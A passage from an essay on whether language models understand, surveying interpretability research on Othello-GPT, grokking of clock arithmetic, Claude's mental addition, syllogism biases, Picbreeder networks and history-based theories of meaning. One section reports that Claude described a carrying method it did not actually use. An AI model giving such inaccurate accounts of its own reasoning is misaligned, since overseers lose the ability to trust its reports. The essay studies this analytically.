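None of these laws was Newton's. When the researchers used a comparison system that had the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered Newton's law every time.

This comparison gives the second system an important advantage. A planet much lighter than the Sun follows almost the same orbit whatever its mass, so the positions contain very little information about the masses in the formula. The language model may therefore have lacked the information to get the size of the force right. But it had the distances, and three of the five formulas don't include distance.

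A more basic defence is that the model didn't need forces, because it was trained only to predict orbits, and one can do that from their shape, as Kepler did. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) supports this. Vafa and colleagues had divided space into thousands of separate tokens, leaving the model to discover which ones stood for neighbouring places. The later study built in general assumptions, such as that nearby positions are similar and that what happens next depends mainly on the recent past. With these assumptions, the same type of network did learn a Newtonian model. How much of the past the network could use affected which kind of model it learned. The failure under one way of training therefore doesn't show that predicting sequences can never lead to Newton's law.

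The 2025 study also tested new Othello models of several designs. When the researchers trained these models to report the board, they often gave a wrong board that allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right one. The models had recovered "enough of" the board to do what they were trained to do. They were also poor at using the board to learn other tasks from a few examples. Because these models chose legal moves only about 90% of the time, they were weaker than Othello-GPT, and the result doesn't overturn what Li and Nanda found. But it suggests that a model can have an internal board that guides its moves without being able to use it for every other task.

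### Ice, snow, fire and yesterday

Vafa and colleagues' 2024 study also gave some large general models a simple test, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two sets of clues left the same seating plans open, it often gave different answers about which further clues could be added, and it scored only 0.21 for compression. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so this result is weak evidence about the best current models, though it shows that the gap isn't confined to small networks.

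More recent work looks inside general models for something less specific than a map. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied whether these models distinguish unlikely events from impossible ones. In an example from *Shades of Zero* (2025), chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, and with fire impossible, while chilling it with yesterday makes no sense. *Shades of Zero* found that people can tell impossible events from nonsensical ones even though they rate both as having almost no chance of happening, so they must be tracking more than how likely an event is.

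Lepori and colleagues took pairs of sentences that differed in this way and recorded a model's activations at the full stop. They averaged the difference between the two sentences' activations over many pairs, which gave a direction from, say, improbable to impossible. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence lay further along the direction. In models with at least two billion weights, this worked at least as well as comparing the probabilities the models gave to the sentences. Neuroscience News' *How AI “Brain States” Decode Reality* reports an accuracy of roughly 85% for improbable and impossible events.

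The researchers found the directions using violations of physics, such as baking a cake in a freezer, but the directions also worked for biological impossibilities, such as someone being born with two wings. Predictions based on the directions also matched people's doubts. For example, only 5% of people thought that someone could clean a cloud. The prediction based on Gemma-2-9B's directions was 9%, while the one based on its sentence probabilities was 57%.

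This helps explain why *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) found that language models do not reliably give possible but unusual events a higher probability than impossible ones. A sentence's probability also depends on whether its words often occur together, among other things, so a model may represent the distinction internally even if its predictions don't reflect it. Judging the models by those predictions alone would underestimate them.

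Still, this evidence is weaker than the evidence from Othello. Lepori and colleagues have only preliminary results showing that pushing activations along these directions changes what a model writes. A model could also have a direction that marks events as impossible without representing why they are impossible, just as someone could learn from other people that fire doesn't chill drinks without knowing how heat works. Lepori and colleagues suggest testing models on sentences that break different physical laws, which would show more about which constraints the models have learned.

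### How good does the inner model have to be?

The taxi models clearly show that a model can fail to understand its world even when researchers can read the state of that world off its activations. The argument for understanding is much better for Othello-GPT, since its inner board also affects its moves in the right way. But the argument still depends on a premise about how accurate and how widely usable an inner model must be, and Chen and colleagues list this among the open questions. They also ask whether requiring an inner model to affect behaviour brings in part of the ability view. It seems to, at least if the inner model has to be useful for many tasks.

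Understanding can't require a perfect inner model. Many people who get around a city easily would draw a bad map of it, and people's everyday ideas about physics contain mistakes. Although Kepler didn't know Newton's law, it is natural to say that he understood the shapes of the planets' orbits but not the forces behind them. One could say something similar about the orbit model if it turned out to represent those shapes.

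The two versions of Othello-GPT are harder to compare. Li and colleagues measured how much each square on the inner board contributed to a model's choice of move. In the version trained on random games, few squares mattered except those that made the move legal. In the version trained on expert games, distant squares often mattered too, as they would to a good player. Beckmann and Queloz take this as a sign that the second version grasps the board as a connected whole. But it made far more illegal moves, and often treated the same position differently when different moves had led to it. The first version has the better model of the board and the rules, but nothing in its training favored good moves over bad ones.

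## From memorised answers to a method: how models learn arithmetic

Researchers examined Othello-GPT after training, when its internal representation of the board had already formed. With simple arithmetic, researchers have watched a method form during training. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) followed a small network as it went from memorising sums to working them out.

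### A clock with 113 hours

The network learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On an ordinary clock, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. The network's clock had 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, so 55 + 71 gave 13 instead of 126.

There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them and kept the rest as a test. Each number was a separate token, and nothing in the input showed that 56 comes after 55.

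The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on the test. Its scores hardly changed for thousands of passes through the training sums, but after about 10,000 its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking", after Robert Heinlein's word for an alien kind of deep understanding. According to Beckmann and Queloz, someone discovered it after going on holiday and forgetting to stop a training run.

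### Adding by turning

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network got its answers. It places each number a on a circle, at the angle

2πka/113

where k is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wind round the circle. The network stores the cosine and sine of this angle, which are the point's horizontal and vertical positions. To add a and b, it has to combine their angles, x and y. The angle-addition formulas do this using only multiplication, addition and subtraction:

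cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The network then gives every possible answer c a score. If z is the angle for c, the score is

cos(x + y − z) = cos(x + y) cos z + sin(x + y) sin z

which is the same as cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, and here that happens only when c is the right answer.

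For 55 + 71 with k = 1, each step is 360/113, or about 3.19 degrees. The number 55 is at 175.2 degrees and 71 is at 226.2 degrees. Their sum is 401.4 degrees, which is one full turn plus 41.4 degrees, the angle for 13. The network doesn't need a separate step to subtract 113, because a full turn around the circle has the same effect.

A single circle doesn't separate neighbouring answers well. With k = 1, the right answer scores 1, but 12 and 14 both score 0.998. The network therefore uses five circles at once, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the scores. If all five count equally, 13 scores 5, while 12 scores

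0.71 − 0.37 − 0.65 − 0.69 − 0.97 = −1.97

and so does 14. A wrong answer may do well on one circle, but only the right one gets full marks on all five.

The researchers tested this account by removing parts of the network's calculation. Removing any one of the five values of k made its predictions much worse. When they kept those five and removed all the others from its output, its error measure fell by 70%. They also replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons in its main processing layer with simple formulas, and its accuracy didn't change. This evidence about a mechanism is unusually complete, but gathering it took a great deal of manual work on a tiny network with only one task.

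### Memorising, building and cleaning up

Once they knew the method, Nanda and colleagues could look for it at each stage of training. They measured how well the network did using only the five circles, and how well it did on the training sums without them.

For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it built the circle method. Its ordinary scores hardly changed, but removing the circles did more and more damage to its answers on the training sums, so it was increasingly working out sums it had previously remembered. Its test accuracy jumped only between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes, after it began to lose its memorised answers.

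The change depended on weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step unless the training examples push it back up. Memorising thousands of separate sums takes more total weight than the circle method, which handles them all. Once the circle method worked, weight decay gradually removed the memorised answers, which were no longer needed. Without weight decay or a similar pressure towards simplicity, the networks never made the switch. With enough training sums, they did well on the test without a long delay.

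The middle phase is awkward for the ability view. After both 2,000 and 9,000 passes, the network gets the training sums right and does badly on the test, yet by 9,000 it has most of a general method inside it. A defender of the ability view could reply that the network already has the ability by then but its memorised answers get in the way, much as a paralysed person may be unable to show her intelligence. That is reasonable, but nobody could have discovered this hidden ability from the network's answers alone.

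The finished network is Beckmann and Queloz's main example of principled understanding. But this understanding is very narrow, since the network can't add on a clock with 114 hours. If ability were the only test, a table of all 12,769 sums, like Block's machine, would count as understanding just as much as the network does. Beckmann and Queloz call the network's understanding "crystallised", because the method stays fixed once training ends. They distinguish it from "fluid" understanding, which would let a model find the rule behind a new type of problem on the spot.

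### Small differences in training

*Clustering and Alignment* (2024) notes that networks trained on modular addition may learn this "Clock" method or a less familiar one called "Pizza", which also arranges the numbers in circles. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found wave-like representations of numbers in many different language models. In networks trained only on addition, though, whether these representations appeared depended on how the tokenizer split numbers.

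Tyler Chang and colleagues also followed small language models through training, in a study Trott describes in *How a model got its weights*. The models' predictions first resembled simple word frequencies, then counts of two-word sequences, then of three-, four- and five-word sequences. Later, the models learned patterns that such counts don't capture.

In a study by Trott and a colleague, models learned to distinguish the meaning of "lamb" in "marinated lamb" from its meaning in "friendly lamb". In the smallest model, some attention heads began to attend to the word that distinguishes the two meanings at about the time the model gained this ability. Disabling such heads made the models worse at telling the meanings apart, but had no effect early in training, before they had learned to do so. In this case, a model's training history is good evidence about its mechanism, whether or not history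 is also part of understanding.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Large language models learn arithmetic alongside everything else in their training text. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path through the model estimates the answer at about 92. Another computes the last digit, which is 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. Combining the two results gives 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

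Finding the last digit is itself addition modulo 10, like adding on a clock with ten hours. Claude seems to do it partly from memory, using features that work like entries in a table of one-digit sums. This hardly counts against Claude, because a general method can include memorised parts. People who add on paper also know 6 + 9 by heart.

The model also uses the memorised parts outside written sums. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was active when the model predicted the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. A model that had only memorised the string "36 + 59 = 95" couldn't have used it to work out the year.

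This account is incomplete, since Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. But given this account, the model is unlikely to be simply recalling the whole sum.

### Asking the model how it did it

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the calculation again and found the same parallel paths as before, with no sign of the method Claude had described.

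Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but had to learn to do the arithmetic internally without such guidance. If so, it gives the explanation a person would give, whether or not it used that method, so its explanation is poor evidence of how it got the answer.

A model that says it carried the one when it used another method may still understand addition. Carrying the one explains why the answer is 95, but not how the model got it. People make similar mistakes. A native English speaker may notice an error by ear but say she found it using a grammar rule she learned at school. She may still understand the rule and be able to apply it.

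The mismatch reveals a gap in the model, because its knowledge of how to explain addition plays no visible part in its mental arithmetic. Claude could both explain the answer and reach it, as Hills's list of abilities requires, but it apparently used separate mechanisms to do so. We would have better reason to credit it with understanding if these mechanisms were connected, for instance if it could use the carrying method to catch a mistake in its quick answer.

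### Very long sums

One way to test whether a model has a general method is to give it longer problems. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models from 2025 to add pairs of random numbers with up to 100 digits and give only the answer. Every model that worked without running code became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most made noticeable errors at 20 digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better when it could write short programs, though it sometimes didn't use them or copied the result wrongly. Newer models may score differently, but the kinds of mistakes are informative.

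Two kinds of error explained 92.4% of the mistakes by Gemini 2.5 Pro without code, 87.9% of those by Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9% of those by GPT-5. In one, the model carried a 1 when a column added to only 9, or failed to carry when it added to 10. In the other, it lined the numbers up wrongly, as if one were written a few columns too far left.

The carrying errors looked largely like independent slips. If a model has a probability p of making a mistake at each borderline column, and there are n such columns, its chance of getting through them all is

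(1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1% and 20 borderline columns, that is about 82%. The alignment errors were stranger. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, apparently because its tokenizer splits numbers into groups of three digits, a grouping that has nothing to do with addition.

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, connect failures like these with a puzzle from Saul Kripke. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Everything you have done with the word "plus" fits addition, but it also fits an invented operation, "quus":

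x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

Kripke asks what makes it true that you meant plus and not quus, a function that matches addition on every sum you have done so far but gives different answers on some others. Barman and colleagues argue that, similarly, success on any finite set of tests can't show that a model has learned the general rule. They report that models did almost perfectly on sums up to the length they had seen in training, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. They say a system that had learned the rule should keep working on longer sums, or get worse only gradually as it runs short of memory and precision.

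Kripke's puzzle can't by itself show that models are worse off than people, because each of us has also added only finitely many numbers. Barman and colleagues accept that Kripke's own solution appeals to a community that corrects its members, which doesn't help identify the mechanism behind someone's answers. The sudden collapse in accuracy is better evidence that a model lacks a general method. The carrying errors that Bie and colleagues found are weaker evidence, since independent slips make accuracy decline gradually. Most people would make many such slips if they had to add 50-digit numbers writing down only the answer.

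### Separating recitation from shared skills

Memorised answers visibly disappeared from the clock network, but in a large language model they remain alongside more general mechanisms. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in OLMo-2, an open model with seven billion weights.

The researchers used the fact that many texts rely on a general skill, whereas only one relies on a memorised passage. Suppose changing a model's weights slightly in one direction raises its error by 0.1 on each of 1,000 texts, so the average rise is 0.1. If a change in another direction raises the error by 10 on a single memorised text and does not affect the rest, the average rise is only 0.01. Directions that matter little on average are therefore more likely to hold memorised passages. The researchers estimated how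 much each direction matters from about 20 million tokens of text, using a measure of how sharply the error curves upwards as the weights change. They then removed the low-scoring directions from three of the model's layers.

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source to consult | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
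| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The model's reasoning was about as good as before, but it had largely lost the ability to recite. Its recall of rare facts, such as who runs a company, also fell much more than its recall of common ones, such as a country's largest city. These results support Beckmann and Queloz's claim that a model contains a mixture of memorised answers, shortcuts and general methods.

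The result for arithmetic is harder to interpret. In a word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote exactly the same steps as the original until it reached 20 + 80 + 160, which it gave as 220. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model had memorised its sums or used a precise method that few other tasks need. If a language model added with a set of circles like the clock network's, the method would work for any addition but be of no use for history or poetry, so this technique might remove it along with the memorised passages. The technique measures how widely a model uses a mechanism, which isn't always the same as whether that mechanism amounts to understanding.

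### When beliefs get in the way of logic

Different mechanisms can also push a model towards different answers, as happens with syllogisms. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) gave GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, arguments such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", where the right next word is "C". Some attention heads at first push the model towards "B", because "all A are" was followed by "B" earlier in the text. Another head then suppresses "B", the term that appears in both premises, and later heads push the model towards "C".

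When the arguments used letters, this circuit was enough to restore the model's full performance with all other attention heads disabled. With true premises about real things, it still recovered much of the performance. With false premises, such as "All people are blond", the circuit was still necessary but no longer sufficient. The first term in the argument should not affect whether the model prefers "C" to "B". Changing it had almost no effect with letters but a large effect with real words, which suggests that the model's knowledge of the world was interfering with its logic.

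The model's logical mechanism seems too limited to describe this as a contest between real logical understanding and prejudice. Suppressing a repeated term gives the right answer to this kind of syllogism without checking that the conclusion follows. Across 15 valid forms of argument, the model's accuracy ranged from 4% to 84%. Kim and colleagues conclude that the mechanism transfers to some other forms but isn't built from abstract logical rules.

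Newer models also have this problem. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how language models still tend to reject valid arguments with implausible conclusions and accept invalid ones with plausible conclusions. It proposes training small add-on components to shift a model's activations towards those it would have for the same argument in abstract form. The organisers of a 2026 competition gave systems 960 syllogisms and scored them on accuracy and on how little believability affected their answers. One entry, *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), combined language models with formal verification to reduce the effect.

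### Does the model understand, or only one of its mechanisms?

Beckmann and Queloz compare a language model to a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone. Training does little to limit how many mechanisms a model learns for the same task, and nothing seems to control them all. Othello-GPT's collection of local rules also fits this description.

People can understand arithmetic even when they aren't using that understanding. A maths teacher who says that 7 × 8 is 56 is almost certainly remembering it, but she still understands multiplication. She could show why it is true with seven rows of eight dots, and if she misremembered it as 54, she could find the mistake. Her case counts against attributing understanding only to the mechanism that produced a particular answer, which would mean that a model understands a sum when it works it out but not when it remembers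 it.

Having a good circuit for logic is not enough, though, for a model to understand logic. The teacher's method matters because she can rely on it when her memory fails. So the most useful cases are those where a shortcut and a general method give different answers. The finished clock network has no such conflict because training removed its memorised answers. GPT-2 Medium does have one, and its shortcut often determines the answer when the premises are false. We can then say that a model understands a subject over the range of cases where its better methods reliably prevail, which may be wide for one subject and narrow for another.

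People also rely on shortcuts. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) found similar patterns in people and models across several kinds of reasoning. Both did well on simple inferences, whatever the subject. On syllogisms, both tended to judge an argument by whether its conclusion was believable. Both did worse still on the Wason selection task, which requires choosing which cards to turn over to check a rule, and the subject matter again made a substantial difference.

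If being misled by a believable conclusion ruled out understanding, hardly anyone would understand logic. Beckmann and Queloz think the important difference is that people can notice a shortcut, override it and look for a simpler principle that covers more cases. They don't always do this, as the syllogism experiments show. But someone who has accepted a bad argument can often see what is wrong with it once a friend replaces the words with letters. One could test a model the same way by having it solve the version with letters and then checking whether it changes its answer to the original.

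## When the same behaviour has different origins

Training shaped the mechanism the clock network uses to add. Training history may also matter to understanding apart from this effect, but that is an open question. The best evidence comes from systems that behave alike but have different origins, especially if they also work alike inside.

### Two ways to draw a skull

From 2008 until about 2016, visitors to a website called Picbreeder could breed pictures. A small neural network generated each picture by taking the position of each point and giving its colour. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and the site made the next 15 by randomly changing the parents' networks. Visitors could also publish a picture for others to continue from. Nobody set a target, and a skull eventually appeared among the descendants of pictures that looked nothing like one.

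Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared the skull's network with one trained by gradient descent, the gradual adjustment of weights also used to train language models. They first rewrote the evolved network in ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then gave a second network the same layers and kinds of neurons, started it with random weights, and trained it to reproduce the skull at every point of the 256 × 256 image. After 100,000 steps, the two skulls looked identical.

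Every point in the picture is an input, so the picture shows the network's whole behaviour at once, whereas we can only sample a language model's answers. Each neuron also has a value at every point, so the researchers could draw a picture of what each one does. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and different neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the gradient-trained network, the neurons form a disorderly patchwork, with no symmetry until the final layer.

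A network can build in symmetry by first computing something that is the same on both sides. One kind of neuron available to Picbreeder's networks turns a number x into

2e^(−x²) − 1

If x is the distance to the right of the centre line, a point at 0.5 and its mirror image at −0.5 both give about 0.56. Anything later layers compute from that value alone will be symmetrical. A network without such a step must learn the two halves separately and make them match.

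The researchers also varied single weights. In the evolved network, one weight changed the height of the skull's mouth and another made it wink. In the network for an apple, one weight swung the stem from side to side. Varying weights in the gradient-trained networks mostly produced meaningless distortions. Kumar and colleagues call the evolved organisation a "unified factored representation" and the gradient-trained networks' organisation a "fractured entangled representation". *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the contrast in causal terms, saying that two representations can be equivalent in what we observe but respond differently to intervention.

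Kumar and colleagues conclude that the evolved network "does know" the skull is symmetrical, a natural conclusion on the inner-organisation view. On a strict ability view, the networks are equal, because varying a weight changes the system instead of giving it a new task. Someone who holds a broader ability view could count how easily each network would learn to draw a different skull. The researchers expect the evolved network to learn this more easily, but varying its weights gives only indirect evidence of this.

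### Was it the history or the wiring?

This comparison can't show that history matters in itself, because the networks differ inside as well as in origin. Picbreeder may also have favoured the evolved network on the test that changes weights. In every generation, people judged the results of small random changes to networks. Networks whose altered versions still looked interesting were likely to leave more descendants, so the process favoured networks that responded to small changes in an orderly way. Nothing in the other network's training rewarded this. The neuron pictures are therefore important because they show the difference without changing any weights.

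Kumar and colleagues checked whether the gradient-trained network is just as orderly, but with its order in combinations of neurons. They looked at such combinations and also changed many weights at once in random directions. Only the evolved skull still varied in meaningful ways. The gradient-trained network's disorder also appeared with a more standard type of neuron. But the study covers only three pictures (a skull, a butterfly and an apple), and the researchers judged mostly by eye which changes were meaningful.

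Later work shows that a network does not need Picbreeder's history to have more orderly insides. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a network to draw the butterfly while a second network tried to compress its activations into a few numbers and rebuild them. The first network had to reduce

error in the picture + λ × error in the rebuilding

where λ sets how much the second error counts. This rewards regular patterns, which are easier to compress. The method didn't work from every random start, and the successful networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less well. But their neurons were more often symmetrical and followed the butterfly's shape better. A version of the method also helped a network learn division on a clock with 97 hours. It typically reached 99% accuracy on new problems after 8,000 training steps, compared with 98,000 using weight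 decay alone.

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the evolved network's pattern of connections but gave those connections random weights. When they then trained the network by gradient descent, some symmetrical features came back. They also started with an ordinary dense network and removed neurons that nearly duplicated others, which cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its features more orderly. To measure how orderly the features were, they changed each weight slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed, say, a skull. Three standard ways of removing weights left the same number but scored zero, so which connections remained mattered more than how many.

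These results suggest that Picbreeder's history mattered because of the wiring and weights it produced. It is less clear which part of that history was responsible. Kumar and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which networks were evolved to match a Picbreeder image, without people choosing, and ended up more bloated than the originals. This suggests the lack of a target mattered more than evolution itself. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) reran Picbreeder with vision-language models in place of people. The pictures differed noticeably from the ones people had bred, but the experiment wasn't designed to reproduce the quality of the networks' representations, so the role of human taste remains open.

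Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models are fractured too. GPT-3 could add three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but got the same sum wrong with chickens, ducks and geese. They tried each question only three times, and GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, perhaps because it had a single method for adding, or because it had learned more separate cases. Howe and Wingate (2026) give better evidence in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*. They found that models can learn separate internal representations of the same thing, for example when the same facts appear in English and Swahili. Early in training, small models kept languages almost entirely separate. Sheppard and colleagues, however, cite orderly structures that researchers have found in language models for counting, colours and days of the week. They suggest that models may be better organised on subjects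 with plenty of training text.

### Programs compiled into weights

To find out whether history matters in itself, we need to keep the mechanism the same and change the history. Engineers can come close by writing a network's weights without training it. *Tracr* (2023) presents a tool that turns readable code into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Interpretability researchers can then test their methods on models they already fully understand. According to the paper, full language models are unlikely ever to be compiled this way. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) addresses the reverse problem of recovering a program from the weights.

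Suppose a programmer compiles the clock network's method of adding with circles into a network with exactly the same weights as the trained one. The compiled network was never trained on sums, but it adds equally well and in the same way. Only the history view gives a reason to treat the two networks differently, as with the Swamp LLM and the trained model it matches.

Someone who holds the history view can appeal to the programmer's intentions. The first can opener was for opening cans, even though no earlier can opener had opened any. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that people's choices in designing an artefact can count as a kind of selection. The programmer chose these weights because they add correctly, so the weights have the function of adding.

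This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the history requirement very easy to meet. The programmers who built Block's look-up table also chose each reply because it was sensible. Intentions can also conflict with what a system does. If a programmer means a circuit to count brackets but it counts commas perfectly, her intention makes it a faulty bracket counter. If people then keep using it because it counts commas, selection gives it the function of counting commas.

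A stricter history view would recognise only functions that come from learning or natural selection. *Tracr* also proposes replacing parts of a trained model with compiled parts to check that researchers have understood the originals, which creates a problem for this view. If a compiled part does exactly what the original did, the next layer receives the same numbers as before. Yet on the strict view, that part of the model has lost its meaning, at least until further training gives it a function.

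### Copied weights

People who use a commercial language model are almost always using a copy. The company trains the model once, then copies its weights to many machines, most of which were not used to train it.

The history view handles this case well. The copy has these weights because the original had them, and if training had produced different weights, the copy would have had those instead. So the copy can inherit functions, as hearts do. The Swamp LLM has no such connection to the trained model it happens to match. Coelho Mollo and Millière apply the same idea of inheritance to systems such as LLaVA, which reuse a finished language model and train only a link between it and an image-processing network. They hold that such a system inherits whatever grounding the language model had.

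However, this means that no one can distinguish a meaningful file from a meaningless one by examining the files themselves. Suppose a drive holds two identical files of weights, one copied from a trained model and the other produced by accident. If an engineer loses the labels, she can't work out which is which. When she copies one to a server, whether the new model's states mean anything at first depends, on the history view, on which file she happened to pick.

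### Learning from a teacher model

Distillation reproduces a model's answers instead of its weights. Developers train a student model, usually a smaller one, to give the same probabilities as a teacher. A common method makes this quantity as small as possible:

−Σ p(w) log q(w)

Here p(w) is the teacher's probability that token w comes next, q(w) is the student's, and the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose a text about Australia's capital breaks off just before the name, and the teacher gives Canberra 0.9 and Sydney 0.1. If the student gives each of them 0.5, the quantity is about 0.69. It falls to its minimum, about 0.33, when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The formula depends on the teacher's predictions, whether or not they are correct about Australia.

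The gradient-trained skull is in effect a distilled model, with the evolved network as its teacher. It learned to match the teacher's output at every point without acquiring the teacher's symmetrical internal structure. On the inner-organisation view, a teacher might therefore understand something that its student does not, even if their answers agree. Researchers can apply what they found in a teacher to a copy of it, but they have to examine a student separately.

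A student model can inherit its teacher's contact with the world, much as people learn from testimony. If the teacher's predictions carry information about Canberra, the student's can too. But the student's inner states are new, so they can't inherit their functions as copied states do, and training selected them for matching the teacher. One reply is that the developers chose this teacher because its answers are usually right, which brings back the dispute over whether training on people's preferences selects for getting facts right or for winning approval.

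Suppose one student learns from an ordinary trained model and another from the Swamp LLM. The teachers give identical predictions, so if the students start with the same weights and receive the same prompts, they will end up identical too. Training has selected both students' states, but only one student's teacher learned from the world. If the prompts themselves supply no link to Australia, the Swamp LLM's student meets the selection requirement but not the information requirement. Coelho Mollo and Millière require both, so they would presumably say its states are not about Canberra.

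### Text that no person wrote

Developers also train models on synthetic text, which other models have written. Chen and colleagues point out that this can improve a model's performance while weakening its link to the things the text describes. A simple example shows how information can be lost. Take a yes-or-no fact that is as uncertain as a coin toss. A writer reports it correctly 90% of the time, and a model that learns from the writer passes on the report correctly 90% of the time. The model's text is then right with probability

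0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

because two errors cancel out. The writer's report carries about 0.53 bits of information about the fact, and the model's text only 0.32. Further steps of the same kind would lose still more.

In extreme cases, repeatedly training models on the output of earlier ones leads to model collapse, in which performance fails irreversibly. Chen and colleagues use this as an example where judging a model by its history and judging it by its ability lead to the same conclusion, since losing the connection to the original data also makes the model worse. The example therefore can't show that history matters in itself.

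A longer chain need not lose anything, though. The tenth copy of a multiplication table is as useful as the first if nobody makes a mistake. If a model happened to write exactly the same training text as a group of people, a new model trained in the same way on either version would end up with the same weights. Even on the history view, we need not treat the two new models differently, because the model that wrote the text had itself learned from people.

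The subject of the text also matters. A computer generated Othello-GPT's training games, but they were real games of Othello, because any complete series of legal moves is one. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that a system in a virtual world needs contact only with the virtual things it is meant to understand. A machine-written description of Paris, by contrast, is connected to the city only through earlier descriptions or pictures. And if someone filled LOOK-UP with distances calculated by EQUATION, the table's entries would no longer include the effects of air resistance.

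### The verdicts side by side

The table assumes that each system answers well across its subject, which for a compiled model may be a single narrow task. The last column shows only whether a system meets the history requirement, because the right history is not enough for understanding.

| System | Ability view | Inner-organisation view | Searle's view | History requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
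| Ordinary trained model | Understands | Depends on the mechanism behind its answers | Program not enough | Met, if learning from text or feedback counts |
| Look-up machine | Understands | Does not understand | Program not enough | Met, if its authors' choices count |
| Chinese room | The whole room understands | Depends on the rulebook | Program not enough | Depends on where the rulebook came from |
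| Swamp LLM | Understands | Same as the trained model it matches | Program not enough | Not met at first |
| Compiled model | Understands its task | Depends on the program | Program not enough | Met, if designers' intentions count |
| Distilled model | Understands | May differ from its teacher | Program not enough | Met, if contact can pass through the teacher |

The ordinary trained model and the Swamp LLM have the same weights but different histories, so comparing them separates history from mechanism most clearly. The look-up machine provides the opposite case, since its history may be acceptable but its mechanism is not.

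The compiled model is useful because people can build one. If its weights match a trained network's, we can ask someone who holds the history view whether understanding requires learning, or whether any history that explains why the system works is enough. A distilled model is a poor test because its mechanism and its history may both differ from its teacher's. The Chinese room doesn't separate mechanism from history either until we know what is in the rulebook and who wrote it.

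Defenders of the history view therefore have a difficult choice about which histories count. If designers' intentions, copying and inherited contact all count, every buildable system in the table can meet the requirement, and the clearest case it excludes is an accident that will never happen. If only learning or natural selection counts, the requirement also excludes compiled models, and defenders then have to explain what the compiled clock network fails to understand about addition when it gets the same answers as the trained network by the same method.

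## Tests for understanding in language models

No arithmetic test could distinguish the trained clock network from a compiled copy of it. Most people can judge a commercial language model only by its test scores, since they can't see inside it and know little about its training. How much evidence of understanding a score provides depends on what else could have produced that score.

### What a right answer is worth

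Suppose an examiner thinks it as likely as not that a model understands the tides, and she asks it a question with four possible answers. If it understands, it has a 95% chance of getting the question right. If it doesn't, it has to guess. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, says that

odds after = odds before × P(right, if it understands) / P(right, if it doesn't)

The fraction here is 0.95/0.25 = 3.8. One right answer raises the probability of understanding from 50% to about 79%, and five in a row raise it to 99.9%.

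Now suppose that a model without understanding would have memorised the questions from its training text, so that it too had a 95% chance of answering each one correctly. The fraction is then 1, and the probability of understanding stays at 50% however many questions the model gets right. A shortcut can weaken the test nearly as much. If the longest answer is right 90% of the time, a model without understanding could do well by always choosing it, and five right answers raise the probability of understanding only to 57%.

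Contamination is the presence of test questions in a model's training data. It gives even people who think history is no part of understanding a reason to ask about a model's history. Someone who holds the ability view, for example, wants to know how the model would do on new questions, and a score on a leaked test is weak evidence of that. Stored answers are what spoil the test, and history matters here only as evidence of them, since they normally come from training. The Swamp LLM was never trained on anything, but if its weights happened to match those of a model that had memorised an exam, it would also pass by recall.

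### Why exams work on people

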